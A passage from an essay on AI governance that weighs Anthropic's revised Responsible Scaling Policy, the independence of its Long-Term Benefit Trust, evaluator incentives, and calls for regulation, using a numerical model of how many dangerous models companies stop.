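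Other people objected more to the broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large revisions and had discussed escape clauses in his earlier writing on such commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic gave up its hard commitments, but thinks breaking them openly is more honest than breaking them quietly later.

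Another commenter was astonished that people had written long replies to Karnofsky without mentioning his and Dario Amodei's financial interests. Anyone can judge Karnofsky's argument about a lone pause, so those interests matter less for it than for his account of what happened inside the company.

When Anthropic changed the policy, it weakened the response that a future warning would trigger. It didn't ignore an existing warning, since it wasn't releasing a model that it had judged too dangerous under the old policy. So a response chosen in advance is only reliable if somebody outside the company can enforce it.

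### Overseers without a financial stake

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, might do some of this. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one of five directors and would later let them elect a majority. Anthropic announced that the trustees had elected a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, which then had seven members.

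The trustees have also gained powers over risk assessment. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because its competitors' models already create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of such a report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The power to approve the reviewer seems especially useful, because it will make it harder for Anthropic to pick a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did.

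The trustees' independence has limits. Existing trustees choose new ones, but Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. The board they help to elect includes two of its co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, who have very large stakes in the company. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The trustees have since gained their majority on the board, which answers part of the complaint, but there is no public case of them forcing the company to do something its shareholders opposed. OpenAI's directors also seemed powerful, but when they fired Sam Altman in 2023, he was reinstated within days.

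Even perfectly independent trustees can act only on what they are told. In the example with 1,000 dangerous models, evaluators report only 504. If the trustees made the company act on all of those reports, it would still release the other 496 models. Regular briefings, which Anthropic now has to give the Trust, won't help much if the people preparing them have misjudged the danger. The trustees would learn more if they could also question evaluators privately and see the evidence behind a reassuring report.

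### Is the problem technical, human or political?

Scholl suspected that alignment is technically hard. But he argued that even if it turns out to be easy, survival may depend on getting basics such as evaluators' pay right, and he thought AI companies were mostly failing to do so.

Scholl is right that a technical solution doesn't remove the need for good judgement, since somebody still has to apply it and check that it worked. But an easier technical problem would help a great deal, even at a badly run company. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 models are dangerous and it stops a quarter of those, releasing the other 150. If better techniques reduced the number of dangerous models to 20, it would release 15, even if its incentives stayed the same. Scholl's argument is most persuasive if just one of those 15 could cause a catastrophe.

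Greenblatt treated both the warning and the response as important. The figures above support him, because the value of a better evaluator depends on what the company does with her warnings. The best reform may therefore differ between companies. Better judgement could help more at a company that already cancels releases after bad test results, while one that routinely overrides its testers needs to change its response first.

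The critic who advises the campaign for a ban on superintelligence thinks the failure lies entirely outside the companies. He argues that outside evaluations achieve little unless the law forces companies to act on alarming results, and says he knows of no company that has blocked or delayed a model because of such an evaluation. He also objects that evaluators let development continue until someone demonstrates a danger, whereas he thinks companies should have to prove their projects safe before continuing.

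People who disagreed with him pointed out that the European Union, California, New York and other places now have relevant laws, and one of them said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting these passed. Legislators may also find it easier to require an evaluation that somebody already knows how to do. One commenter noted that American drug regulation also grew in stages before manufacturers had to prove that their products were safe and effective. A METR employee has said that the organisation aims to explain the danger clearly rather than to persuade people, so that governments can respond with better information if they become more willing to act.

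These replies answer the claim that there is no regulation, but they answer only part of the larger objection. Most of the rules described earlier make companies publish their plans or accept an assessment, and a company can do both and still release a model that worries its evaluators. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that evaluation can sometimes stop a release without a law, although OpenAI's own staff did the evaluation. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge strengthen the critic's case for regulation. If a company would lose too much by stopping alone, a rule that also applies to its competitors would make it easier to stop. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation.

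Reversing the burden of proof would make the company wait when the evidence is ambiguous, but it wouldn't remove the effect of pay or affiliation. Someone like Ruth could find the company's proof of safety convincing for the same reason she found the engineers' explanation convincing, so an impartial judge would still be necessary.

The hardest part may still be technical. The British AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. An evaluator with no ties, complete access and a government ready to enforce her verdict might still have to say that she doesn't know whether a model is safe, because nobody understands these systems well enough. The assumption that evaluators see evidence of danger in 90% of dangerous models may therefore be much too optimistic.

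Suppose the true figure is 30%. With the other steps unchanged, the company stops only about 8% of dangerous models. Perfect judgement, reporting and response would raise this to 30%. If the tests exposed every danger but the same flawed people read the results, it would rise to 28%. It would probably rise further, because clear results would be harder for Ruth to misread and her managers would find it harder to justify ignoring them.
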